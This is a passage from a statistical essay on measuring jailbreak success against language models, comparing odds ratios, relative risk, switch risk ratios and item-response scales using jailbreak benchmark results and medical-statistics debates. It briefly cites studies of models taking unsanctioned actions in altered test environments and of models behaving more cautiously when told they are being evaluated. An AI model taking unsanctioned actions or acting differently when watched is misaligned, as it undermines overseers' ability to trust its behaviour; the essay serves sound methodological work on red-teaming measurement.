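| 96% to 98% | 2.04 | 1.02 | 200 |

This suits their purpose, which is to find out what influences a model, not to forecast damage. Their first test environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so they altered the environments until some appeared. The baselines therefore depend on these alterations as well as on the models, which makes a measure that compares changes without regard to the starting rate attractive. Jailbreak researchers who use a pilot to pick requests with mid-range baselines are in much the same position.

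The obvious objection to the odds ratio is that harm to people depends on how many events occur. The last column differs by a factor of 17 between changes with the same odds ratio. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in *Is OR "portable" in meta-analysis?* with a risk that rises from 96% to 99.5%. The odds ratio is 8.3, which sounds dramatic, but only 35 more people in 1,000 have the outcome.

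Percentage points per request aren't always the best measure, even when the aim is to count events. Goel and colleagues note that an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, a rise from 1% to 5% per attempt raises the chance of at least one success from 9.6% to 40.1%, while a rise from 50% to 54% raises it only from 99.90% to 99.96%. When one success causes all the damage, the change at the low baseline matters far more, as the institute's researchers claim. But this is because the relevant event is a successful attacker, and the percentage-point difference in the chance of that event measures the effect directly.

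The case for odds is therefore strongest when the aim is to compare susceptibility, but it relies on an assumption found in the institute's statistical model. When Järviniemi and colleagues pool several models and environments, they give each combination its own baseline but assume that a given feature adds the same amount to the log-odds everywhere. If the true shift depends on the baseline, the single fitted number is an average over the baselines the experiment happened to include.

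### Is the odds ratio portable?

Epidemiologists call a measure portable if it keeps its value when the baseline changes. Doi and colleagues started a dispute in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* by proposing that medical researchers replace relative risk with the odds ratio, arguing that, of the two, only the odds ratio is portable.

They assume that researchers should want a portable measure. Xiao and colleagues disagree. They consider it an advantage that relative risk and the risk difference vary with the baseline, because the importance of an effect to a patient also depends on the baseline. The two sides have different uses in mind. Variation with the baseline helps researchers judge how much an effect matters in one setting, but makes it harder to predict the effect in another.

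Doi and colleagues then argue that relative risk fails the test because, when they hold the odds ratio fixed, the relative risk changes with how common the outcome is. The arithmetic is right, but Xiao, Greenland and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the reasoning circular because it assumes a constant odds ratio from the start. If the relative risk is held at 2 instead, the odds ratio changes. It is 2.1 for a rise from 5% to 10%, 2.7 for 20% to 40% and 6.0 for 40% to 80%. Relative risk has a ceiling, so it can't stay constant at every baseline risk, but that doesn't show that real treatments keep the odds ratio constant.

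The evidence on whether odds ratios vary with the baseline is less clear than either side suggests. Doi and colleagues pooled 140,620 trials from 14,960 meta-analyses and found no correlation between odds ratio and baseline. Xiao and colleagues object that pooling mixes unrelated treatments and outcomes, which can hide a pattern within each. They separately analyzed 40,243 meta-analyses, each with at least three studies, from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of medical reviews. In nearly half, the rank correlation between odds ratio and baseline was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Most of the correlations were negative, meaning that odds ratios tended to be higher where the baseline was lower.

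Comparing trials of the same treatment is the right approach, but "nearly half" is weaker evidence than it sounds. With three, four or five studies, unrelated numbers produce a rank correlation beyond 0.5 in either direction between 33% and 42% of the time. The negative direction of the correlations is harder to attribute to chance, but an artefact may explain part of it. A control group that happens to have few events both lowers the baseline and raises the odds ratio, as also happens in jailbreak studies with small control samples.

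Xiao and colleagues consider it a serious concern that journalists and doctors mistake odds ratios for relative risks. In their rejoinder, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), Doi and colleagues call this trivial next to relative risk's lack of portability. They recommend analysing the data with odds ratios and converting the final result to risk ratios or risk differences for readers. A pooled odds ratio can also differ from a value shared by every subgroup, a property called non-collapsibility, which they defend as expected behaviour rather than a bias.

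Xiao, Greenland and colleagues replied that the proposed conversion is biased, and compared the relative risk and the odds ratio in 20,198 Cochrane meta-analyses. How steady each ratio was varied by setting, and in some cases only the relative risk was portable. They conclude that neither ratio is portable in every setting and that researchers should report how an effect changes with the baseline.

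That conclusion seems right, and it applies to attacks on models as well as to medicines. A log-odds shift is a fair way to compare susceptibility if the researcher has checked that it stays roughly constant across baselines, for example by running one attack on one model with several sets of requests whose baselines differ. Without such a check, an odds ratio of 18 on one model and 6 on another does not establish that the first is more susceptible at an equal baseline. Psychometricians have a separate argument for log-odds, based on a hidden tendency to comply, but that tendency is also an assumption about the model.

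### Counting the living or the dead

Another approach is to work out which measure should stay constant from how the treatment acts. It goes back to Mindel Sheps's 1958 paper *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, whose title Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) reuse for their own account. Relative risk gives different answers for deaths and for survivals, so Sheps proposed comparing death rates when a treatment prevents deaths and survival rates when it causes deaths. A harmful treatment can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so its effect is best expressed as a share of those people.

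Huitfeldt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary penicillin trial. Suppose 1% of people in every population have a gene that makes penicillin trigger a severe allergic reaction, and some people have such reactions for other reasons, at a baseline rate that varies between populations. If the baseline is 0.5%, the rate with penicillin is 0.5% plus 1% of the remaining 99.5%, or about 1.5%. In their calculations, as the baseline rises from 0.1% to 10%, the relative risk falls from 11 to 1.09 and the odds ratio from 11.1 to 1.10, although penicillin has the same effect in every population. Only the ratio of the proportions without a reaction stays constant, at 0.99.

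The equivalent for a jailbreak is an attack that turns a fixed share s of refusals into compliance and never the reverse. The success rate under attack is then

p₁ = p₀ + (1 − p₀)s

and rearranging gives (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀) = 1 − s. The ratio of refusal rates is the same at every baseline, while the other measures change. If s is 30%, a model with a baseline of 1% goes to 30.7% and one with a baseline of 90% goes to 93%. The gains are 29.7 and 3 points, and the odds ratios are 44 and 1.5.

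Huitfeldt and colleagues call the factors that make a treatment work "switches", and their measure the switch risk ratio, or switch relative risk. It has two formulas:

- (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), the proportional fall in refusals, if the attack raises compliance
- (p₁ − p₀)/p₀, minus the proportional fall in compliant answers, if the attack lowers compliance

The measure is 0 if the rates are equal. This existing statistic is enough for an attack that works, though choosing it over others requires a reason. The second formula suits defences. If a system prompt works by turning some compliant answers into refusals, the proportional fall in successful attacks is the natural figure to compare across models.

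The choice of measure makes a large difference to predictions. *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes* (Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson, 2018) gives the example of a side effect that rises from 2% to 3% in a trial. Where the baseline is 10%, the predicted rate is 15% with a constant relative risk, 14.4% with a constant odds ratio, 11% with a constant difference and 10.9% with a constant ratio of unaffected people.

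The poetry results allow a similar exercise in which the predictions can be checked against an actual rate. Applying the effect on Qwen3-max to Magistral-medium's baseline of 22.9% predicts a success rate of 434% by relative risk, which is impossible. The prediction is 92.5% by the odds ratio, 75.4% by the percentage-point difference and 64.6% by the switch relative risk. The actual rate was 77.2%. One pair of models proves little, since the two may differ in susceptibility.

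A better test keeps the models the same. Bisconti and colleagues report rates for twelve kinds of harm, each with 100 requests sent to all 25 models, and the baselines range from 5.1% to 12.4%. These are the rank correlations between baseline and effect across the twelve:

| Measure | Correlation with baseline | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | −0.94 | 3.1 to 7.9 |
| Odds ratio | −0.74 | 4.3 to 12.7 |
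| Switch relative risk | +0.24 | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Percentage points | +0.12 | 24.6 to 44.7 |

For this attack, the odds ratio depends strongly on the baseline. It is about 12 for the three kinds of harm with the lowest baselines and between 4 and 8 for the three with the highest. The switch relative risk also varies, but its variation has little to do with the baseline. The data are not enough to distinguish it from the difference in percentage points, because the two measures are nearly proportional when baselines are this low and this close together. The comparison also covers only twelve kinds of harm, which differ in more than their baselines.

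The constant-share argument requires that the attack works in only one direction, that the share of susceptible requests is the same in the groups being compared, and that susceptibility is unrelated to whether the model would have complied anyway. The last condition is doubtful for jailbreaks, because borderline requests are probably both the most likely to be answered without an attack and the easiest to unlock with one. A model with a high baseline already answers those requests, so its remaining refusals are harder to overcome and an attack removes a smaller share of them.

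### When attacks also cause refusals

Some attacks turn compliance into refusal, contrary to the premise that attacks never do. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 2.27% of the harmful requests in prose and 0.60% in verse, so at least 74% of the requests it answered in prose were ones it did not answer in verse. That minimum assumes that it also answered in prose every request it answered in verse. In the MLCommons tests, Maple and colleagues found that three of eight systems gave fewer harmful answers under attack than without it. In the earlier version, Goel and colleagues found that all but one of the attack tactics made at least one system safer.

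Maple and colleagues could not tell which of several possible reasons explained their results. A model may recognise the form of an attack and refuse because of it, or it may fail to understand the disguised request. A judge may also fail to recognise a harmful answer in an unusual format.

Suppose an attack turns a share s of refusals into compliance and a share r of compliant answers into refusals. The success rate becomes

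p₁ = (1 − p₀)s + p₀(1 − r)

and the proportional fall in refusals is no longer s but s − r × p₀/(1 − p₀). The error is r multiplied by the baseline odds, so it is tiny at low baselines and large at high ones. With s at 30% and r at 20%:

| Baseline | Under attack | Points | Switch relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.5% | +29.5 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | +15 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | −10 | −0.13 |

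The same attack, with the same two shares throughout, looks effective on the first model, useless on the third and counterproductive on the fourth, so no single measure of effect could be constant across them. For models that refuse nearly everything, the switch relative risk is still a good approximation even if the attack sometimes backfires, provided r is not many times larger than s. This condition failed on Haiku 4.5, where compliance fell from a 2.27% baseline, which can happen only if r is more than 43 times s.

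Huitfeldt and colleagues explain that a medical trial generally cannot measure both shares, because nobody can observe the same patient with and without the treatment. A jailbreak researcher can send the same request to the same model with and without the attack and count the changes in each direction. Goel and colleagues include both counts among their benchmark's outcomes. But responses vary from run to run, so some requests will switch in each direction even if the attack does nothing. Researchers can estimate how many by sending the plain requests twice.

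## Checking whether a difference between models comes from the scale

A separate argument for log-odds comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and attitudes with tests. A test records only whether a pupil answered each question correctly, not how close a wrong answer came. Psychometricians therefore assume that a continuous quantity lies behind each answer, and that the answer is correct when this quantity passes a threshold. For jailbreaks, the equivalent assumption is that the model has some hidden level of resistance to each request. An attack lowers that resistance, and the researcher sees only whether it fell far enough for the model to comply.

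Suppose resistance varies from one response to the next, and F(t) is the share of responses with resistance below t. If the model complies whenever resistance is below t, the baseline success rate is p₀ = F(t). An attack that lowers every response's resistance by s raises the success rate to p₁ = F(t + s). The size of the increase depends on both s and how many responses had resistance just above t before the attack.

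If resistance follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then s is exactly the log-odds shift. A shift of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, with these results:

| Baseline | Under attack | Gain in points | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.1% | 11.1 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 64.9% | 44.9 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 38.1 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 96.7% | 16.7 | 1.2 |
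| 95% | 99.3% | 4.3 | 1.05 |

The attack lowers resistance by the same amount at baselines of 20% and 95%, but measured in percentage points it looks ten times as strong at 20%.

### What a pass mark does to gaps between groups

Education researchers know this problem well, because American schools report the percentage of pupils who score above a chosen cut-off and so count as "proficient". Ho (2008), in *The problem with “proficiency”*, criticised using this percentage to track progress and the gaps between groups. REL Midwest's *Knowing Who Is Proficient Isn't Always Sufficient*, a brief based on a later talk by Ho, gives an example in which every pupil in a lower-scoring and a higher-scoring group improves by the same amount, so the gap between the groups' average scores stays the same.

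If the cut-off is near the middle of the lower group, that group's proficiency rate rises by 10 points and the higher group's by 3, so the gap shrinks by 7 points. If the cut-off is near the middle of the higher group, the lower group's rate rises by 4 points and the higher group's by 10, so the gap grows by 6 points.

For jailbreaks, the severity of the requests acts as the cut-off. If one team tests an attack on two models with mild requests, and another team tests the same attack on the same models with severe requests, they could disagree about which model it affects more.

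This also happens with real test results. The Shanker Institute's *Proficiency Rates And Achievement Gaps* compares average scores with proficiency rates in a national mathematics test for nine- and ten-year-olds between 2009 and 2011. In a quarter of states, the two measures gave conflicting results for how the gap between poorer pupils and the rest had changed. In five states, the gap grew on one measure and shrank on the other. The institute notes that some of these changes may be due to chance.

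Converting the rates to log-odds helps, but it doesn't always recover the true difference. *When Measuring Achievement Gaps, Beware the Proficiency Trap* (Eduwonkette, 2008) compared seventh-grade mathematics results in the Bronx and in the affluent suburbs of neighbouring Westchester. Proficiency rose from 43% to 58% in the Bronx and from 73% to 83% in Westchester, so the gap in rates fell from 30 percentage points to 25, but the gap in average scores grew from 28 to 30. In log-odds, the proficiency gap goes from 1.28 to 1.26, so the conversion removes nearly all of the false narrowing but doesn't show the widening in scores.

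Schools can settle such questions by looking at the scores, and occasionally jailbreak researchers can too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) counts a response as a successful attack if it scores 6 or more, so the researchers could also compare average scores. Usually, though, the judge gives only a yes or a no, and researchers can't observe the model's underlying resistance.

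### Differences that no change of scale can remove

Some conclusions hold whatever the hidden scale looks like. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) identified which ones do for experiments on memory. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, for instance that people forget faster in one condition, or that an attack affects one model more. Loftus interpreted a single set of recall rates using four possible curves linking the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. Forgetting was faster in the second condition with two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions with the third, and slower in the second condition with the fourth.

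If researchers know only that the success rate rises as hidden resistance falls, they can interpret an interaction only if it is a crossover, where the order of the results reverses. Suppose an attack takes model A from 10% to 60% and model B from 20% to 50%. A starts below B and finishes above it, so A has moved further on any scale that keeps the rates in order. If A instead went from 10% to 40%, it would be below B both before and after the attack, and some order-preserving scale would make the two increases equal.

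An attack that raises one rate and lowers another also produces an interaction that no rescaling can remove. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that different role prompts changed a 14% success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. In the MLCommons benchmark, the changes for different kinds of harm also have opposite signs, but Maple and colleagues report only one negative change. It amounts to about five of that category's 192 control responses, so chance could explain it.

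Knowing that success rates follow an S-shaped curve does not help in interpreting interactions, because one part of such a curve steepens while another flattens. Loftus concludes that S-shaped curves are no better for this purpose than curves that merely rise. The argument also depends on no rate being exactly 0% or 100%.

With at least three models and three conditions, another check becomes possible, which measurement theorists call double cancellation. The rates below are an example from Loftus, relabelled as models and conditions:

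| | Condition a | Condition b | Condition c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model r | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Model q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Model p | 10% | 35% | 55% |

The models keep the same order in every condition, so there is no crossover. Suppose that on some scale each result is the sum of a contribution from the model (p, q or r) and one from the condition (a, b or c). Since 70% is more than 65%, r + b must exceed q + c. Since 45% is more than 35%, q + a must exceed p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the rates for those two cells are 50% and 55%, which requires r + a < p + c. Therefore no scale can give each condition the same effect on all three models.

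*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of this 33 years later. It also shows that the problem can occur away from a ceiling or floor. Driving 10 km/h faster shortens a 100 km trip by 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but by only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

They recommend thinking about the hidden process instead of the measured outcome. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* is more sceptical of this advice, because even in a carefully fitted model of a hidden process, a removable interaction depends on that model's scale and matters only to the extent that the scale itself is of special interest. Using a log-odds shift likewise requires a reason to be interested in the log-odds scale.

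### Why the logit and not another curve

The threshold picture alone doesn't favour log-odds. Each of the common measures stays constant under a different shape of F:

| Distribution of hidden resistance | Measure that stays constant |
|---|---|
| Uniform: every level equally common | Percentage-point difference |
| Logistic | Log-odds shift |
| Normal | Probit shift |
| Exponential, thinning out towards low resistance | Relative risk of compliance |
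| Exponential, thinning out towards high resistance | Proportional fall in refusals |

The epidemiologists' dispute over portability is, in these terms, a dispute about the shape of F.

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch supplied the best-known reason to prefer the logistic curve. In the Rasch model, the log-odds (or logit) of a success are θ − b. For jailbreaks, θ is the model's readiness to comply and b is the request's resistance. An attack adds s to θ. Now send one request plain and under attack, and keep only the cases where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. The ratio of their probabilities is

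P(only the attack succeeds) / P(only the plain request succeeds) = e^(θ + s − b) / e^(θ − b) = e^s

Both θ and b cancel, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard requests and for every model. With a shift of 2, cases where only the attack succeeds should be 7.4 times as common as cases where only the plain request succeeds. Only the logistic curve has this property. Researchers with paired results can test for it by using a separate set of responses to sort the requests into easy and hard ones, then checking whether the ratio is similar in both groups.

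The Rasch model also requires every request to separate compliant from resistant models equally sharply, and safety benchmarks do not meet that condition. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of up to 192 models on eight benchmarks, using a two-parameter model in which the log-odds are a(θ − b) and a is the request's "discrimination". Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal values on all eight.

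When a varies across requests, a fixed change in θ shifts the log-odds by a different amount on each one. If θ changes by 0.5, the odds change by a factor of 1.3 where a is 0.5 and by a factor of 12 where a is 5. The same attack on the same model could therefore have quite different odds ratios on two request sets.

Some defenders of the Rasch model would change the test instead of the model. *How Interaction Denies Objectivity*, from a website devoted to Rasch measurement, argues that researchers should construct their data to avoid such interactions. This is reasonable for a school exam, but in a safety test, removing the requests on which an attack has an unusual effect could hide where the AI model is most vulnerable.

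Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested something close to the reverse of an attack by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every request, the median shift in θ was 1.69 log-odds units. They then used a "person-fit" statistic, which flags answer patterns that are improbable for a model with the given θ. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it flagged 35% of the models that were cautious throughout and 90% of those that were cautious in only one category of harm. The rates differ because a uniform shift looks like an ordinary model with a different θ. The same statistic could show whether a jailbreak lowers resistance on all requests or only on some.

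Fitting a hidden scale can also make models look more distinct than the evidence supports. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks. On one of them, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their values of θ ran from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safety scores of 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart. That benchmark has 1,000 requests, so a score of 99.9% means one unsafe answer, and a second would have halved that model's odds of a safe answer. On every benchmark, θ and the raw score put the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The fitted model mainly adds distances between models, and those distances depend on the assumed curve.

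### When probit gives a different answer

The probit scale replaces the logistic curve with the normal one. A rate's probit is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution has that share below it, so 50% becomes 0 and 2% becomes −2.05. Near the middle, the two scales are almost interchangeable. The following comparison matches the two shifts so that both take a baseline of 50% to 88.1%:

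| Baseline | Under attack, constant logit shift | Under attack, constant probit shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 13.1% | 19.1% |
| 20% | 64.9% | 63.2% |
| 80% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

The predictions differ by less than two percentage points at baselines of 20% and 80%, but at a baseline of 0.1% one is nearly four times the other. The choice of scale therefore matters most when a researcher compares a model that refuses almost everything with one that doesn't, or predicts an attack's effect on rarer kinds of compliance than those tested.

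Both curves also assume that the success rate can reach 0% and 100%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes extended models with a lower and an upper limit, originally meant to account for lucky guesses and careless mistakes. If a separate filter blocks 10% of requests whatever the model does, the success rate can't exceed 90%. A shift of 2 among the remaining requests could then raise the overall rate from 85.5% to 89.4%, which looks like a shift of only 0.4. Such limits seem to matter little when there are no attacks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a lower limit improved the fit on one of the eight benchmarks, by one of their two criteria, and that adding both limits improved it on none.

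### Twelve models under the same attack

Pal's study of twelve models lets us check directly whether one attack shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every model. Each model received 400 harmful requests, 80 from each of five categories, first plain and then inside published jailbreak templates. An automated classifier judged the responses, and one person rechecked about a tenth of them. Pal reports the success rates, the gains, and the log-odds shifts with their standard errors. The relative risks and probit shifts below follow from the success rates.

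| Model | Baseline | Attack | Points | Relative risk | Odds ratio | Log-odds shift (standard error) | Probit shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | +59.0 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 2.90 (0.19) | 1.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | +49.6 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 2.30 (0.17) | 1.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | +48.4 | 3.9 | 9.3 | 2.23 (0.17) | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | +43.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 2.28 (0.19) | 1.34 |
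| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 25.4% | +20.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 1.91 (0.26) | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | +42.4 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 2.39 (0.20) | 1.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0% | 41.0% | +35.0 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 2.39 (0.23) | 1.33 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | +14.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 1.79 (0.31) | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | +10.8 | 7.0 | 7.9 | 2.06 (0.41) | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.8% | 12.0% | +10.2 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 2.01 (0.41) | 0.92 |
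| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | +11.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 2.03 (0.39) | 0.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | +7.6 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 1.73 (0.41) | 0.78 |

The gains in percentage points differ nearly eightfold, but the log-odds shifts all lie between 1.7 and 2.9. Pal concludes that the attack shifts the log-odds by roughly the same amount at every model size.

The comparison between the smallest and largest Qwen models depends on the measure. The attack raised the success rate by 59.0 percentage points on the 0.5B model and 10.8 on the 72B model. The relative risk is higher for the large model (7.0 versus 6.0), but the odds ratio is higher for the small one (18.1 versus 7.9). If the attack had shifted the small model's log-odds only as much as the large model's, the small model's success rate would have risen by 39.5 points. On the log-odds scale, the difference in baselines therefore accounts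 for about 29 of the 48 points between the two gains, and the small model's greater susceptibility accounts for the rest. However, the difference in log-odds shifts, 0.84, is less than two standard errors.

Near-constancy on the log-odds scale would be better evidence for that scale if the others did clearly worse. One way to check is Cochran's Q test, which asks whether results differ by more than sampling error would explain. A low p-value counts against a single shared effect. Here the six small models are those up to 7B:

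| Scale | Range | Mean, small models | Mean, large models | p-value for one shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 7.6 to 59.0 | 43.9 | 14.8 | below 0.001 |
| Probit shift | 0.78 to 1.73 | 1.37 | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Log-odds shift | 1.73 to 2.90 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.07 |
| Log of relative risk | 1.36 to 1.95 | 1.60 | 1.83 | 0.22 |

The data fit a constant probit shift poorly, even though probit and logit are often treated as equivalent. But a constant relative risk fits at least as well as a constant odds ratio, and it reverses the comparison. On the relative-risk scale, the attack affects the large models slightly more. A constant relative risk is impossible at high baseline success rates, but no baseline in this study is high enough to show where it fails. The proportional fall in refusals, which suited the poetry attack, ranges from 8% to 67% here.

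Because the log-odds shift in this one study was nearly constant across models, their different baselines can explain most of the eightfold spread in percentage points, without any difference in susceptibility. This result covers one attack over one range of baselines, and it doesn't establish that log-odds are the correct scale for jailbreaks.

It also doesn't establish that small and large models are equally susceptible. The gap between their average shifts is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.7, and Pal's correction for judge errors nearly eliminates it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), a study of attacks through search results, uses a better method for such claims, testing whether the data can rule out differences in odds larger than 1.5-fold or 2-fold. On Pal's uncorrected figures, that method rules out a twofold difference between the groups' average odds ratios,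 but not a 1.5-fold one.

Qwen2.5-0.5B is the main exception to the pattern. It starts below Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B and finishes above both. Because of this crossover, no change of scale can make the three shifts equal. But the differences in rates are only about 4 to 6 points, and each is within about two standard errors. Almost a third of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses under attack were also incoherent. If incoherent responses were not counted as successes for any model, Qwen2.5-0.5B would finish below the other two and the crossover would disappear.

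Any difference in susceptibility could also come from factors other than size. Pal ran most of the small models locally in compressed form and used hosted versions of the large ones, with different text-generation settings. The large models also tend to be newer or to have had more safety training, and the Llama family mixes two generations. The published rates are averages of rounded category rates and may be off by half a percentage point, which matters at the lowest baselines. If Gemini-2.5-Pro's baseline were 1.3% or 2.3% instead of 1.8%, its shift would be 2.06 or 1.48, respectively. Pal, an independent researcher, did the work alone, starting from a hackathon in June 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

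### Other studies that fit attacks on a hidden scale

Several recent studies analyse attack success on a log-odds or similar scale, but they mostly assume that the shift is constant instead of testing whether it is. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* fits a single statistical model to 20,812 attacks, with a separate baseline for each target model but one effect per instruction feature across all targets. The data-void study likewise uses a separate baseline for each search topic and reports one odds ratio for each factor.

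*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models the logit of the success rate as a linear function of the difference in capability between the attacking model and its target. The paper justifies this on the grounds that success rates follow an S-shaped curve as the difference grows. By Loftus's argument, this is not enough to justify the logit in particular, because a probit curve is also S-shaped.

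*Escaping Alignment* (2026) offers a rival scale, −log p, the negative logarithm of the success rate. It borrows a model from physics to describe repeated attempts on the same request. In this model, each request has a hidden barrier, and the predictions are about −log p. A fixed reduction in −log p multiplies the success rate by a constant, so it corresponds to relative risk, not the odds ratio. The experiments set the attack strength so that typical success rates were between 1% and 5%. At 5%, −log p differs from the negative log-odds by only 0.05, so requests with rates that low cannot be used to tell which scale is right. At 50%, the difference is 0.69, so requests that succeed about half the time are much more useful for choosing between the two scales.

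## Handling small control samples and zero counts

When the baseline is low, the control condition contains very few successes. Pal's baseline of 1.8% on three of the large models is about seven successes in 400 responses. That small count limits the precision of any ratio measure that compares an attack with the baseline, however many responses the researcher collects under attack.

### The rarest outcome determines the error

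The variance of a rate p is p(1 − p)/n, and a small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/[p(1 − p)] times as much. The variance of the log-odds is therefore

[p(1 − p)/n] / [p(1 − p)]² = 1/[np(1 − p)] = 1/(np) + 1/[n(1 − p)]

Here np is the number of successes and n(1 − p) is the number of failures. The standard error of the log odds ratio is √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), where a and b are the numbers of successes and failures in the attack condition, and c and d are the same counts in the control.

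The smallest count dominates a sum of reciprocals. Even if the other three counts were infinite, the 95% interval would still reach this far either side of the estimate:

| Smallest count | Interval multiplies and divides the odds ratio by at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

In the violent crimes category of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, 3 of 192 control responses were unsafe, compared with 352 of about 2,112 under attack. The odds ratio is 12.6, with a naive 95% interval of 4 to 40, and 97% of the variance comes from the count of 3. One more unsafe control response would have lowered the odds ratio to 9.4, and one fewer would have raised it to 19. Either change would have moved the percentage-point difference by only about half a point. The naive 95% interval for that difference is 12.7 to 17.5 points.

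### Sparse-data bias

Small counts also make odds ratios too high on average. In the violent crimes example, one fewer control success raises the odds ratio by half, while one more lowers it by only a quarter. If the expected number of control successes really were 3, about 5% of samples would contain none and give no finite odds ratio. In the rest, the odds ratio would average about 30% above its true value.

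Greenland, Mansournia and Altman (2016), in *Sparse data bias*, describe this as a bias away from "no effect" that arises when some combination of exposure and outcome has too few observations. One of their examples is a study of leukaemia and fathers' radiation exposure in 24 children. Only one child with leukaemia had an unexposed father, and only one healthy child had an exposed father. The odds ratio was 57, but moving one child with leukaemia from the exposed group to the unexposed group cuts it to 19.

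A large total sample does not prevent sparse-data bias, because a regression with many variables divides the data into small cells. Greenland and colleagues cite a study of intensive care after joint replacement in which the odds ratio for smoking rose from 10.6 to 65 after the researchers adjusted for other variables. They used 12 variables in all for only 120 admissions. Such an increase is the typical sign of this bias. An analyst who adds separate terms for each model, harm category and prompt template to a jailbreak regression runs the same risk. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 samples, yet many of their combinations of model and test environment contained no unsanctioned behaviour. They left 6 of their 23 models out of one comparison because the data were inconclusive.

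### When the control has no successes

With no control successes, the odds ratio requires division by zero. The usual remedy, the Haldane–Anscombe correction, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts. Consider two imaginary studies of the same attack. One finds 0 successes in 50 control responses and 30 in 50 under attack. The other finds 0 in 500 and 300 in 500. The corrected odds ratios are

(30.5 × 50.5)/(20.5 × 0.5) = 150

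(300.5 × 500.5)/(200.5 × 0.5) = 1,500

Both studies measured success rates of 0% without the attack and 60% with it, but the second odds ratio is ten times the first. The correction replaces the zero count with about half a success, which is 1% of 50 responses and 0.1% of 500. The odds ratio therefore depends mainly on the number of control responses. If the two studies had tested different models, a reader might conclude that the attack affects one of them ten times as strongly.

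The following table applies several remedies to both studies and to the violent crimes counts. "Firth" and the prior are explained below.

| Method | 0/50 and 30/50 | 0/500 and 300/500 | 3/192 and 352/2,112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected odds ratio | no finite value | no finite value | 12.6 |
| Adding 0.5, or Firth | 150 | 1,500 | 10.8 |
| Prior range of 1/39 to 39 | 70 | 744 | 9.8 |
| Exact 95% interval | 16 upwards | 199 upwards | about 4 to 60 |

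**Adding a constant.** *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for medical reviews, warns that adding 0.5 to each count usually biases results towards no difference. It also biases them in one direction when the two groups differ in size, and jailbreak studies often have far more attacked responses than controls. With no successes in 192 control responses and none in 2,112 under attack, the corrected odds ratio is 0.09, which would mean that the odds of success were eleven times lower under attack.

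One alternative scales the constant to the size of each group. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* gives a formula that adds n₁/(n₁ + n₀) to the attack condition's counts and n₀/(n₁ + n₀) to the control's. This returns an odds ratio of exactly 1 when both groups have no successes, but it adds very little to a small control group. If the control group for violent crimes had produced no unsafe responses instead of three, the odds ratio would have been 77 with the 0.5 correction and 462 with the scaled one, a sixfold difference from the same counts.

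These choices have affected published medical results. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, object that Cochrane's software adds 0.5 even for a pooling method that does not need it. They calculate that the correction understated the benefit by a factor of nearly two in a review of antibiotics given during labour to prevent infection in newborns.

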